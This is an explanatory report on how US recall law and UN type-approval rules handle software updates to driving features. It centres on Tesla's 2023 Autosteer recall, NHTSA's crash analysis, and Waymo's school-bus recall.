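In the December filing, Tesla told NHTSA that the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might, in certain circumstances, not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. "Controls" here means driver monitoring and limits on use. Drivers misuse Autosteer in this sense when they aren't ready to intervene, or when they don't notice that it has switched off or is operating in conditions it handles badly. The recall of FSD Beta earlier that year concerned what the car did on the road.

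The defect therefore causes harm only when the driver isn't watching the road. Tesla still estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect, since all of them had Autosteer with the old controls. It had found nine warranty claims that might be related, though such claims are weak evidence here, as they were in the FSD Beta recall.

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. In autumn 2023 it presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla, and on December 5 Tesla decided on a recall, again without agreeing with the agency's analysis. When the agency closed the investigation the following April, it wrote in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". That is a generous reading, because Tesla conceded in its filing only that the controls "may not be sufficient".

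Tesla and NHTSA disagree about what a maker owes to a driver who ignores the instructions. According to Insurance Journal (2024), Tesla has repeatedly said that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. (Autopilot, in NHTSA's usage, is Autosteer and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control working together.) On Tesla's view, a driver who looks away is at fault. NHTSA considers such misuse foreseeable and expects a maker's controls to be strong enough for the behavior the feature encourages. NHTSA's view fits a Level 2 feature better, because such a feature depends on the driver's supervision, and a design that makes it easy to stop supervising is weak in an essential part.

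### The five parts of the remedy

Tesla described the remedy only in general terms in its filing. There is a more exact account in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter that the agency sent to Tesla in May 2024:

| Problem | What the new software did | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A driver turns the wheel and cancels Autosteer without realizing it, while cruise control stays on | Added a setting in which a single pull turns on both functions, and overriding the steering cancels both, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update; drivers can switch it on and off |
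| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Demands more attention near traffic controls, such as stop signs, on those roads | Drivers can still use it there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they turn Autopilot on | Monitors them more closely in the first moments | Tesla later changed the sensitivity and the period it samples |
| Drivers stop paying attention during the trip | Suspends Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements | The number depends on whether a cabin camera is available |
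| Alerts are small and far from the driver's line of sight | Enlarges the text and moves it higher on the center screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

None of this changes how Autosteer follows a lane or which obstacles the car can detect. The first item comes closest, since it slows the car after the driver overrides the steering. If Autosteer could not recognize a fire engine stopped in its lane before the update, it still couldn't afterwards. The remedy could help only by getting the driver to look up in time.

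Tesla also took a mild approach to the use of Autosteer off the highway. It left the feature available on other roads and required drivers to pay more attention there, rather than trying to confine it to controlled-access highways. On its page *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla tells owners that the recall does not disable Autosteer and that their cars are safe to drive.

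The car's hardware determined what an owner got and when. Tesla first updated cars that had both a cabin camera and one of the two newest generations of Autopilot hardware. Eight days after the recall filing, it still had no remedy for the oldest Model S and Model X cars, according to its service center bulletin *Update Vehicle Software to Incorporate Additional Autosteer Controls* (2023). When the software arrived, a Model S owner who already watched the road and left the new single-pull setting off might have noticed hardly any difference.

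### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The evidence behind the recall comes mostly from crash reports. NHTSA analyzed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on at the time or shortly before (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

The investigators reviewed the crashes in two batches. For 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, they examined video from the cars' cameras, data logs and event data recorders, which store what a car was doing just before an impact. The second batch covered 510 crashes through the end of August 2023, drawn from reports that makers must file under a standing NHTSA order. For these, the investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some crashes. The second batch is therefore weaker evidence, though NHTSA drew similar conclusions from both.

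NHTSA then set aside 489 of the 956 crashes. In 165 of them another vehicle was at fault, and in 131 there was too little information to judge. Another 75 involved FSD Beta. The rest were mostly crashes in which Autopilot had not been fully on or had nothing to do with the outcome. That left 467 crashes in three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path
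- 145 in which the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road
- 111 in which the driver had apparently canceled Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on

All the deaths in these 467 crashes were in the frontal group, which included 13 fatal crashes with 14 deaths.

The frontal crashes also provide the best evidence about attention. For 109 of the 143 in the first batch, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. A car traveling at 70 miles per hour covers about 155 meters in five seconds. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight of the 109 crashes.

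Most of the drivers made little use of that time. NHTSA could establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, for instance, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. The crash also happened outside the conditions Tesla had designed Autosteer for, because the road was a rural highway with cross traffic.

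The most damaging finding about the old controls is that drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement. Tesla's cars had long inferred that a driver's hands were on the wheel from the force applied to it, so an inattentive driver could pass the check by resting a hand on the wheel while looking at something else.

The accidental cancellations were a different problem, known as mode confusion, in which a driver is wrong about what the car is doing. A driver might turn the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer but not notice, because cruise control was still holding the speed. In 43 of the 55 such crashes in the first batch, the driver had overridden the steering less than five seconds earlier. The single-pull setting addresses this directly because overriding Autosteer also makes the car suddenly slow down, which is hard to ignore.

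NHTSA's analysis covered only crashes, so it left out drivers who caught Autosteer's mistakes in time. Many people who crash without any automation were not looking at the road either. The 956 cases therefore show that Autopilot's controls let some drivers stop supervising, with fatal results, but not how common this was per mile or whether the same people would have crashed less without Autopilot. NHTSA could find a defect without those figures, but it would need something like them to show that the remedy had removed it.

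### How Tesla compared with other makers

NHTSA also got information from other makers of Level 2 systems and tested some of their cars. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with loose limits on when and how people can use its system.

When a driver using Autopilot tried to adjust the car's path by hand, the wheel resisted, and if the driver persisted, Autosteer switched off. The other systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centering while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The agency also criticized the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, while other makers tend to use words such as "assist". The five-part remedy did not change the wheel's resistance or the name.

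Comparing crash numbers between makers is harder because they learn about crashes in different ways. A Tesla can automatically report a crash to the company if it has a cellular connection and its antenna survives. But Tesla mostly gets this data only when the crash sets off an airbag or another device with an explosive charge, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record, so Tesla may never hear about many of the others. NHTSA found that Tesla's system had missed some crashes that happened with Autopilot on.

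Most other makers rely on customers to report crashes, so they may miss even more than Tesla does. A simple count could therefore make Tesla look worse just because its cars report more of their crashes. NHTSA acknowledged this problem but judged that it did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and other makers. It also based its finding on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard had been visible. That is a reasonable way to find a design weakness, but it doesn't produce a crash rate that can be compared before and after an update.

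### Why NHTSA doubted the remedy

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars with the new software in the three groups from the earlier analysis, with no recorded injuries. In nine crashes the car hit something in front of it, in six it lost traction, and in five the driver had apparently canceled Autosteer by accident.

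The 20 crashes after the recall show that the remedy did not prevent every crash, though nobody had promised that it would. Crashes were less frequent after the recall, but the comparison is too rough to show whether the remedy worked. The 20 crashes occurred over four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. In roughly the last year of its earlier analysis, NHTSA had put 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 17 a month. But Tesla was still sending out the remedy during the later period, NHTSA's count was preliminary, and neither figure is adjusted for how many miles people drove with Autopilot on.

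NHTSA's own test is more informative, though narrow. Engineers at the agency's research center compared cars before and after the remedy with the cabin camera obscured, and found no difference in when the driver warnings began. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024) described this more broadly as no difference in the warnings before and after the recall, but NHTSA's letter supports the finding only for an obscured camera. The result still matters because a driver who wants to look at a phone has a reason to cover the camera, and some of the recalled cars have no cabin camera. The test does not show how well the remedy works when the camera has a clear view.

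The single-pull setting was meant to prevent mode confusion, but owners who received it over the air had to find it in a menu and turn it on. Drivers who don't know they are confusing two modes have little reason to look for it. NHTSA also found that drivers could change the setting while driving.

NHTSA also noticed two updates that Tesla had left out of the recall. One was meant to reduce hydroplaning crashes, in which a car slides on a film of water. The other concerned high-speed collisions in lanes that force drivers to turn. NHTSA had pointed out both conditions to Tesla before the recall. These updates also make the remedy's effect harder to measure. If crashes on wet roads fell in 2024, the hydroplaning update might be the reason, since none of the five parts of the recall remedy improves the car's grip.

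Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety of automated driving, told the Associated Press that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. He regarded the recall as an attempt to pacify NHTSA. The optional setting and the decision to leave Autosteer available off the highway support his view. The one-week suspension fits it less well, because losing a feature they want gives drivers a reason to change their behavior.

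NHTSA asked Tesla for data that could largely show whether the recall worked. It requested the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and the number of warnings and suspensions. It also asked how many drivers had the single-pull setting turned on, and whether Tesla had calculated how many crashes each part of the remedy should prevent. Tesla's answers were due on July 1, 2024. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) extended the deadline for seven of the questions to August 28 so that Tesla could adapt its submission to a new upload system. That memo, dated August 21, 2024, is the latest known document from the inquiry. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query or announced a finding since.

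### Completion and effectiveness

Tesla delivered the remedy quickly to almost all the recalled cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 cars as remedied, or 89.7%, for the first quarter of 2024. By the end of 2025 the total was 2,007,492, or 98.8%, which left 23,728 cars without the remedy. Tesla reported that none of the recalled cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported. That is hard to believe of a fleet that goes back to 2012, so some of the unremedied cars have probably left the road.

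As in the FSD Beta recall, a car counts as remedied once it has the right software. Tesla tells owners of cars with a cabin camera and newer hardware that they need only version 2023.44.30 "or later". Such a car counts as remedied even if its owner has never turned on the single-pull setting, or if it runs a later version in which Tesla has adjusted the checks, as it did with the closer monitoring just after a driver turns on Autopilot.

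Judging whether the recall worked requires knowing what drivers did after the update, and public records of individual crashes often omit this. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a 2024 Model Y that left an interstate in Missouri. Tesla reported that driver assistance was on but redacted parts of its filing. A car of that model year probably had the recall update from the factory or soon after. Without knowing whether and when the car warned the driver, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the new controls failed or worked but were not enough.

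### How Tesla's driver monitoring has changed since

Tesla had loosened its checks on drivers before the recall. In August 2023, *Tesla Faces More Questions From Feds on Autopilot Safety* (Insurance Journal, 2023) reported that NHTSA had demanded an explanation for a software change that let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for longer. The agency feared that this "relaxation of controls" would make drivers less attentive. In the December recall, Tesla agreed to strengthen the controls.

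Most of the known changes since then concern FSD (Supervised) rather than Autosteer on its own. They do not directly undo the recall remedy, and NHTSA excluded FSD from its recall query. But FSD and Autosteer are both Level 2 features, and many owners use FSD on the same highways.

In May 2024 Tesla began releasing FSD version 12.4, which largely replaced the steering-wheel check with the cabin camera. According to the release notes in Electrek's *Tesla releases update to remove steering wheel nag, shuts down sunglasses loophole* (2024), the camera was the main check only while it had a clear, continuous view of the driver's eyes. If the driver wore sunglasses or a low hat, or the cabin was too dark, the car went back to using both the camera and the force on the wheel. Continued inattention still led to a "strikeout".

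A good argument for this change, made in Not Tesla App's *Tesla to Eliminate the Steering Wheel Nag in FSD v12.4*, is that a camera can in theory judge attention much better than a steering wheel can. NHTSA's crash analysis suggests why, since drivers had passed the old checks while failing to respond to the road. The drawback is that a driver with no hands on the wheel needs longer to take over. Because version 12.4 removed a reminder about the hands and improved the check on the eyes, neither "looser" nor "stricter" fully describes it.

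In 2025, FSD version 13.2.9 (software version 2025.14.6) made driver monitoring less sensitive to brief glances away from the road in cars with Tesla's newer hardware. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that the release notes did not mention the change. Owners noticed it, and Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, confirmed it, calling the update "much needed". Some drivers had complained that the system was too strict. Their complaint deserves some weight, because people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off for no good reason. But drivers who had come to rely on a prompt after a certain length of glance got no official notice that it would now come later or not at all.

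In September 2025 a hacker who studies Tesla's code found new messages in software version 2025.32.3. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that a car would now suggest using FSD when it detected drowsiness or drifting out of its lane. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla that this would promote FSD to drivers who might be unable to supervise it, contrary to Tesla's own manuals. She also asked about a public statement from August that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention". A message to stay focused with FSD encourages a sleepy driver to keep going, although one could argue that the driver is safer with FSD than without it, at least for the few minutes it takes to find somewhere to stop.

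In December 2025, Elon Musk went further, saying in reply to a question on X that drivers could text while using FSD version 14.2.1, depending on the surrounding traffic (Fortune, 2025). Nearly all US states ban texting while driving, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*. The BBC article *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?* reports Musk's reasoning that many people text anyway and are better off doing it with the software on. Tesla says that cars with FSD features have seven times fewer major collisions.

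Musk's argument would be sound if the number of people who text stayed the same and FSD drove more safely than a distracted human. The first condition is doubtful, because people are likely to text more if the car stops warning them. Tesla's collision figure doesn't establish the second, because it doesn't isolate drivers who were looking at their phones. It comes from cars whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, and many presumably were. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal also dispute Tesla's safety figures. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), they told NHTSA in June 2026 that Tesla compares different kinds of crash outcome, compares its new cars with the whole US fleet, and relies on incomplete crash data.

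That same month, Tesla released FSD version 14.3.3 (software version 2026.14.6.7). According to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026), Tesla described the driver monitoring in its release notes as more sensitive and accurate, with better tracking of where the driver is looking. EVBase, an electric-car website, reported that the update prompted drivers less often. Both may be true, because a camera that follows the eyes more accurately will raise fewer false alarms even if the standard for attention has not changed. Relaxing the standard would also reduce alerts. Neither an owner nor a regulator who sees only a count of warnings can tell which of these happened.

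There is some evidence that the camera still misses a good deal. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News investigation. Electrek reports that the investigation had found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. It's impossible to tell from social media videos how often this happens, and some may be staged. But some drivers told NBC that they had evaded the camera by covering it or wearing sunglasses, according to Capitol Releases. Version 12.4 was supposed to close the sunglasses loophole in 2024.

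## When must a software update in the United States be declared a recall?

A carmaker in the United States must declare a recall when it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect or don't meet a federal safety standard, whether the repair is a new part or new software. An update that fixes neither problem isn't a recall, however much it changes the way the car drives. The carmaker doesn't need NHTSA's permission to send either kind of update.

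Disputes are therefore about whether a defect exists, and the maker usually gives the first answer.

### What counts as a safety defect, and who decides

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (Safety Act) is the legal basis for recalls. It covers defects in a vehicle's performance as well as in its construction, components or materials, so software can be defective even when every physical part of the car is sound. A defect relates to safety when it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for "unreasonable", such as a number of crashes or complaints per thousand cars.

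Failing to meet a federal safety standard is a separate ground for a recall, but it rarely matters for driving features. No federal standard specifies how a Level 2 feature must steer or how closely it must monitor the driver.

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a maker must notify the government and the owners once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it is related to safety. NHTSA can also make that decision itself, but this takes longer because the agency must first publish an initial decision and give the maker and anyone else interested a chance to argue against it. NHTSA can then make a final decision and order the maker to notify owners and repair the cars.

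A maker that still disagrees can go to court. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification*, Part 577 of the federal vehicle rules, contains the sentence that a maker must use to tell owners it is contesting the decision. NHTSA relied on persuasion in both of Tesla's 2023 recalls, probably because it is quicker. A maker can also apply for an exemption by arguing that a defect is inconsequential to safety, and NHTSA must invite public comment before granting one.

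### What the maker has to do next

Once a maker has decided that its cars have a safety defect, it has four duties:

1. It reports the defect to NHTSA within five working days. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), known as Part 573, lists the contents. They include the number of vehicles, the share likely to have the defect, the risk, the remedy, and a chronology of the events that led to the decision.
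2. It notifies owners within 60 days of filing that report. The letter is headed "IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL" and explains what may go wrong, under what conditions, what precautions to take in the meantime, and how to complain to NHTSA if the maker doesn't fix it.
3. It remedies the defect free of charge, as the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* requires. This usually means a repair, though the maker may instead replace the vehicle or refund its price, less depreciation.
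4. It reports its progress to NHTSA for eight quarters and then once a year for three years. Congress set this schedule in 2021, when Part 573 required only six quarterly reports. The maker counts the vehicles it has repaired and those it can't reach, for example because someone has exported or scrapped them.

NHTSA does not approve the software at any of these steps. The maker must normally send the agency a draft of the owner letter at least five working days before mailing it, but doesn't have to submit the new software for testing. The maker can also install the remedy before reporting the defect, and often does when the update is wireless.

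Part 573's five-day deadline runs from the day someone determines that the defect is related to safety, so a maker could delay the report by delaying that decision. NHTSA, citing a 1987 court decision in *United States v. General Motors*, says the five days start when the maker knew or should have known of the defect. That reading is sensible, but it means the agency has to establish afterwards what the maker should have known, and when.

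### The emergency-light update of 2021

In late September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that helped them detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. If a car detected such lights while Autopilot was on, it alerted the driver and changed its speed. The month before, NHTSA had begun investigating Tesla crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles were stopped. Tesla did not file a recall for the update.

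On October 12, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla to ask why it had not filed a recall for the update. The agency said a maker must file a recall notice if it uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It asked which incidents had prompted the update, how Tesla had chosen the cars that received it, and why some cars couldn't receive it. It also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons were. Tesla had until November 1 to answer. Failing to respond fully could cost it up to $22,992 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $115 million.

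NHTSA's most awkward request was for Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash the agency was already investigating. If Tesla found that the update would have prevented some of them, it could hardly deny that the old software had a safety problem, but if the update would have made no difference, Tesla would be admitting that it had done little about the crashes that worried the regulator.

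Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon professor who later criticized the Autosteer remedy, thought NHTSA clearly wanted a recall, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*. Detecting emergency lights could reasonably be seen as a new ability, though, rather than the repair of an old one, since the driver of a Level 2 feature is supposed to notice a parked fire engine. If every safety improvement implied that the previous version was defective, makers would also have a reason to hold improvements back. This argument is weaker when, as here, the improvement addresses the crashes that a regulator is investigating.

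Tesla does not appear to have filed a recall for the emergency-light update, and NHTSA does not appear to have ordered one or ruled on whether the update repaired a defect. The wider investigation continued for more than two years and led to the December 2023 recall of Autosteer, whose remedy addressed drivers' attention rather than emergency lights.

NHTSA's letter may still have changed Tesla's practice. Two weeks after receiving it, Tesla decided to recall the cars in which an update had caused false collision warnings and needless braking, even though it had already sent out a fix over the air. That case was easier to classify because the update had broken something that used to work.

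### Two inquiries that NHTSA closed without a recall

In 2026 NHTSA closed two investigations of Tesla features after the company changed the software, in both cases without a recall. One concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner use a phone to move the car a short distance through a parking lot. The other concerned "phantom braking", in which a car on cruise control, Autopilot or FSD suddenly slows for no visible reason. These accounts come from the agency's closing documents, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on Summon and its *ODI Resume* (2026) on unexpected braking.

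| | Actually Smart Summon (PE24-033) | Unexpected braking (PE22-002) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 6, 2025 | February 16, 2022 |
| Closed | April 3, 2026 | June 29, 2026 |
| Cars covered | About 2,585,000 | 695,000 |
| Reports | 159 incidents | About 25,900 cars |
| Crashes | 97 | None |
| Injuries | None | None |
| Tesla updates that NHTSA listed | Six, from January to November 2025 | Two, in February and March 2022 |
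| Action recorded | Closed with over-the-air updates | Closed without a manufacturer action |

Per car, reports of phantom braking were about 600 times as common as reports of Summon incidents. NHTSA closed both inquiries because it considered the danger low. In a typical phantom-braking complaint, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the car stayed in its lane. Cars using Summon hit things, mostly parking gates, neighboring cars and short posts, but slowly enough that no airbag deployed and no car needed towing.

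The number of reports therefore doesn't decide whether a recall follows. Tesla recalled the rolling-stop function in 2022 without knowing of any crash, injury or warranty claim. The difference is probably the harm that could result, since a car that rolls through a stop sign can hit a cyclist. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a highway could also cause a serious crash if a truck is close behind. But with about 25,900 cars affected and no known collision, NHTSA had reasonable grounds for thinking such a crash unlikely.

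It is harder to tell how much the updates helped. When NHTSA opened the inquiry, it had received 314 complaints of unexpected braking, more than 200 of them in the previous seven weeks. It noted that reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, but also that complaints had tended to arrive when the subject was in the news. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints in total, so if the yearly figures count the same kind of complaint, roughly 800 came in between the opening of the inquiry and the end of 2023. Tesla had sent out both updates by March 2022. Some of the later complaints may describe earlier events, but the updates don't seem to have ended the problem quickly.

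NHTSA did not publish a count of crashes before and after each Summon update. Four of the six updates concerned cameras blocked by snow or condensation, a problem the agency linked to only two crashes. The other two improved the detection of gates and other objects. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reported that the agency had found the updates adequate, but in the closing document NHTSA gives only the low number and low severity of incidents as its reasons for closing the investigation.

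NHTSA attached the same caveat to both decisions. Closing the Summon investigation "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", and the agency may take further action if circumstances warrant. Tesla therefore can't cite either closure as proof that the software is safe. The closures also don't require Tesla to carry out the duties that come with a recall, such as writing to owners or reporting every quarter how many cars have the fix.

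### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, declared a recall for software it had already fixed. Its cars drive without a human driver, so they are well above Level 2, but the same recall law applies to them.

Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that an update caused the fault. Its software already had a function meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software would sometimes classify a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while children might still be crossing.

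Waymo noted the first known case on September 22 and identified the cause in October. It installed a fix in all 3,067 vehicles between November 5 and 17, decided on a recall on December 2, and filed the report on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo had already repaired every vehicle and, because it owned them all, had no other owners to notify, so filing the report was almost all that remained of the usual recall procedure.

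According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers do. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is also investigating incidents in Austin from January 2026.

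On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as it had for Tesla's Autosteer remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based partly on the agency's filing, says the total number of incidents is not public.

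This shows that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the fix, but not that the fix made no difference. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and almost a year has passed since then, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the monthly rate had dropped by three-quarters. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but there may have been incidents without one, because a citation requires someone to report or witness the violation and an officer to act on it. The later incidents may also have a different cause, and NHTSA intends to find out whether they do.

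### Is "recall" the wrong word?

After the FSD Beta recall became public in February 2023, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that the word "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update.

He has a point about the word, since to most people a recall means taking the car back to a dealer. An owner whose car was fixed overnight by a software update may be puzzled to get a recall letter weeks later. Headlines about two million recalled Teslas also make a software change sound like two million workshop visits. If people too often hear the word used for repairs that need nothing from them, they may take less notice when a recall does require them to book an appointment.

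Legally, a recall consists of a report, a notice and a free remedy, and it has never required the car to be taken anywhere. There are strong reasons to keep all three even when the remedy is delivered over Wi-Fi.

The most important part of a recall is the report the maker has to file. Much of what outsiders know about Tesla's 2023 recalls comes from its filings, including the software versions, the dates and the number of warranty claims. The public knows from Waymo's filing that an August update caused the school-bus problem. Release notes for an ordinary update seldom explain what was wrong before, and makers have little reason to volunteer it.

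A recall also requires the maker to describe its remedy, which NHTSA can then check. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As a stopgap, Waymo restricted where and when the cars could operate in bad weather. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo that the company had not yet described the final remedy and had to do so in an amended report. NHTSA's queries into Waymo's school-bus fix and Tesla's Autosteer remedy likewise began with remedies that the makers had put on record. No remedy is on record for the Summon updates, so if the crashes continued, NHTSA would have to start again by determining whether a defect exists.

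Wireless updates have made the recall letter to owners less necessary. NHTSA says the letter is meant to motivate owners to get their cars repaired, and few owners need motivating when the car installs the repair itself. The letter still has some value for owners who have not connected their car to Wi-Fi, or who want to know why it now behaves differently. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) would make a modest change by letting owners ask to receive recall notices only electronically. The committee has sent the bill to the full House, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*.

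Congress could also address Musk's objection by giving recalls that need no workshop visit a different name. This would do little harm as long as manufacturers' duties stayed the same. Exempting wireless repairs from those duties would be much worse, because manufacturers now fix many of the most serious faults in driving features wirelessly.

### When an update makes a feature bolder

Recall law covers the repair of defects, so it mostly doesn't apply when an update makes a feature take more risks. If Tesla sends the Model S owner a version of Autosteer that brakes later behind slower traffic, it has no recall to file unless it decides that the later braking is a safety defect. If crashes follow and Tesla restores the earlier braking, it may well have to file a recall report, and the public would then learn about the original change from that report.

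Tesla filed a recall for its rolling-stop feature more than 15 months after adding it. Waymo filed its recall less than four months after the faulty release, but by then its cars had passed stopped school buses in at least two states. If nobody finds a defect, no recall is filed, as with Tesla's 2025 update that made FSD more tolerant of brief glances away from the road.

Requiring a report on every change might not be an improvement. Makers send many updates, most of them harmless, and NHTSA would struggle to read all the reports. An update that makes a car drive more boldly isn't always more dangerous, since a car that hesitates in the middle of an intersection can also cause a crash. If the rule slowed down every update, it would also delay fixes.

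However, the present rule gives makers a reason to avoid the word "defect". A maker that decides it has repaired a safety defect faces a public filing, letters to owners, years of progress reports and probably bad press. If it regards the same software as an improvement, it faces none of these. That judgment is sometimes honest, as it may have been with the emergency lights, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it is.

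NHTSA gets around this mainly by using its legal power to demand information during an investigation, but it first needs some reason to suspect a problem, and even then it may learn of a fix late. Topka (2025) emailed Waymo on November 24, 2025 (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to ask whether it had made an appropriate software fix for the school-bus violations. Her office had been investigating them for more than a month, and Waymo had finished installing the fix a week earlier.

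## How do systems of prior approval deal with software that changes later?

Under type approval, a maker must get the authority's agreement before sending drivers an update that takes a feature outside its approval. But the maker is the first to judge whether an update does that. If it decides the update doesn't, it can release the update without anyone outside the company examining it.

### What Regulation 156 covers

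The main rules are in *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries apply UNECE's vehicle regulations. Regulation 156 took effect in January 2021 and covers cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive new software, over the air or by cable.

Regulation 156 covers how a carmaker manages its updates. Other UN regulations, such as Regulation 79 on steering and Regulation 171 on Level 2 features, limit how a car may steer or brake. A carmaker can therefore comply with Regulation 156 and still send out a bad update.

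Approval has two stages. The maker first has to show that it has a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. In the Netherlands, RDW or a testing body it appoints audits these procedures, and RDW then issues a certificate valid for up to three years. RDW can recheck the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. In the second stage, the maker applies for approval of a vehicle type, and the authority tests a vehicle of that type to see whether the maker has put the documented measures in place.

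Most vehicle regulations involve measuring something on a car. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval authority VCA, describes the regulation on software updates as very different, because VCA staff assess a company's management system and interview people about it. A maker needs a certificate for that system to get new vehicle types approved, but its existing approvals stay valid if the certificate expires.

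The EU has phased in the regulation. New vehicle types have generally needed the approval since July 2024. Every new complete car has also needed it since July 2026 if its maker sends updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. Many older cars that still receive updates probably never had to meet the regulation.

### An identifier for approved software

An RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number) links the software relevant to one UN regulation to the approval given under that regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, and one car can have several identifiers, such as R79SWIN for steering and R171SWIN for Level 2 features.

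The maker has to change an RXSWIN only when an update leads to an extension of the approval or to a new approval, so it doesn't work as a version number. Suppose a car leaves the factory with an R171SWIN of "A" and gets four updates in a year, of which only the third needs an extension. The identifier stays at A through the first two updates, changes to B with the third, and stays at B after the fourth, so the car has had five versions of the software but two identifiers.

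The maker keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers before and after every update, along with checksums or similar data that would reveal tampering with the files. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the register. If a car doesn't store the identifier, the maker must declare the car's software versions to the authority and renew the declaration whenever a version changes.

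The maker must also keep a list of the vehicles each update is meant for. Such records would have helped NHTSA when it investigated Teslas in poor visibility and didn't know which cars had received the relevant update.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a maker has a Level 2 feature with approval under Regulation 171 and wants to make the car brake later behind slower traffic, as in the Model S example. Under the UN rules, it would do the following:

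1. **Look for side effects.** If automatic emergency braking relies on the same software to judge the speed of the car in front, the maker has to identify that connection.
2. **Compare the update with the approval.** The maker considers whether entries in the approval documents need to change, whether the test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the approval.
3. **Record the assessment.** The record covers the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, which of them are type-approved, and whether the maker asked for approval.
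4. **Notify the authority** if the change affects the approval, and wait for its decision.
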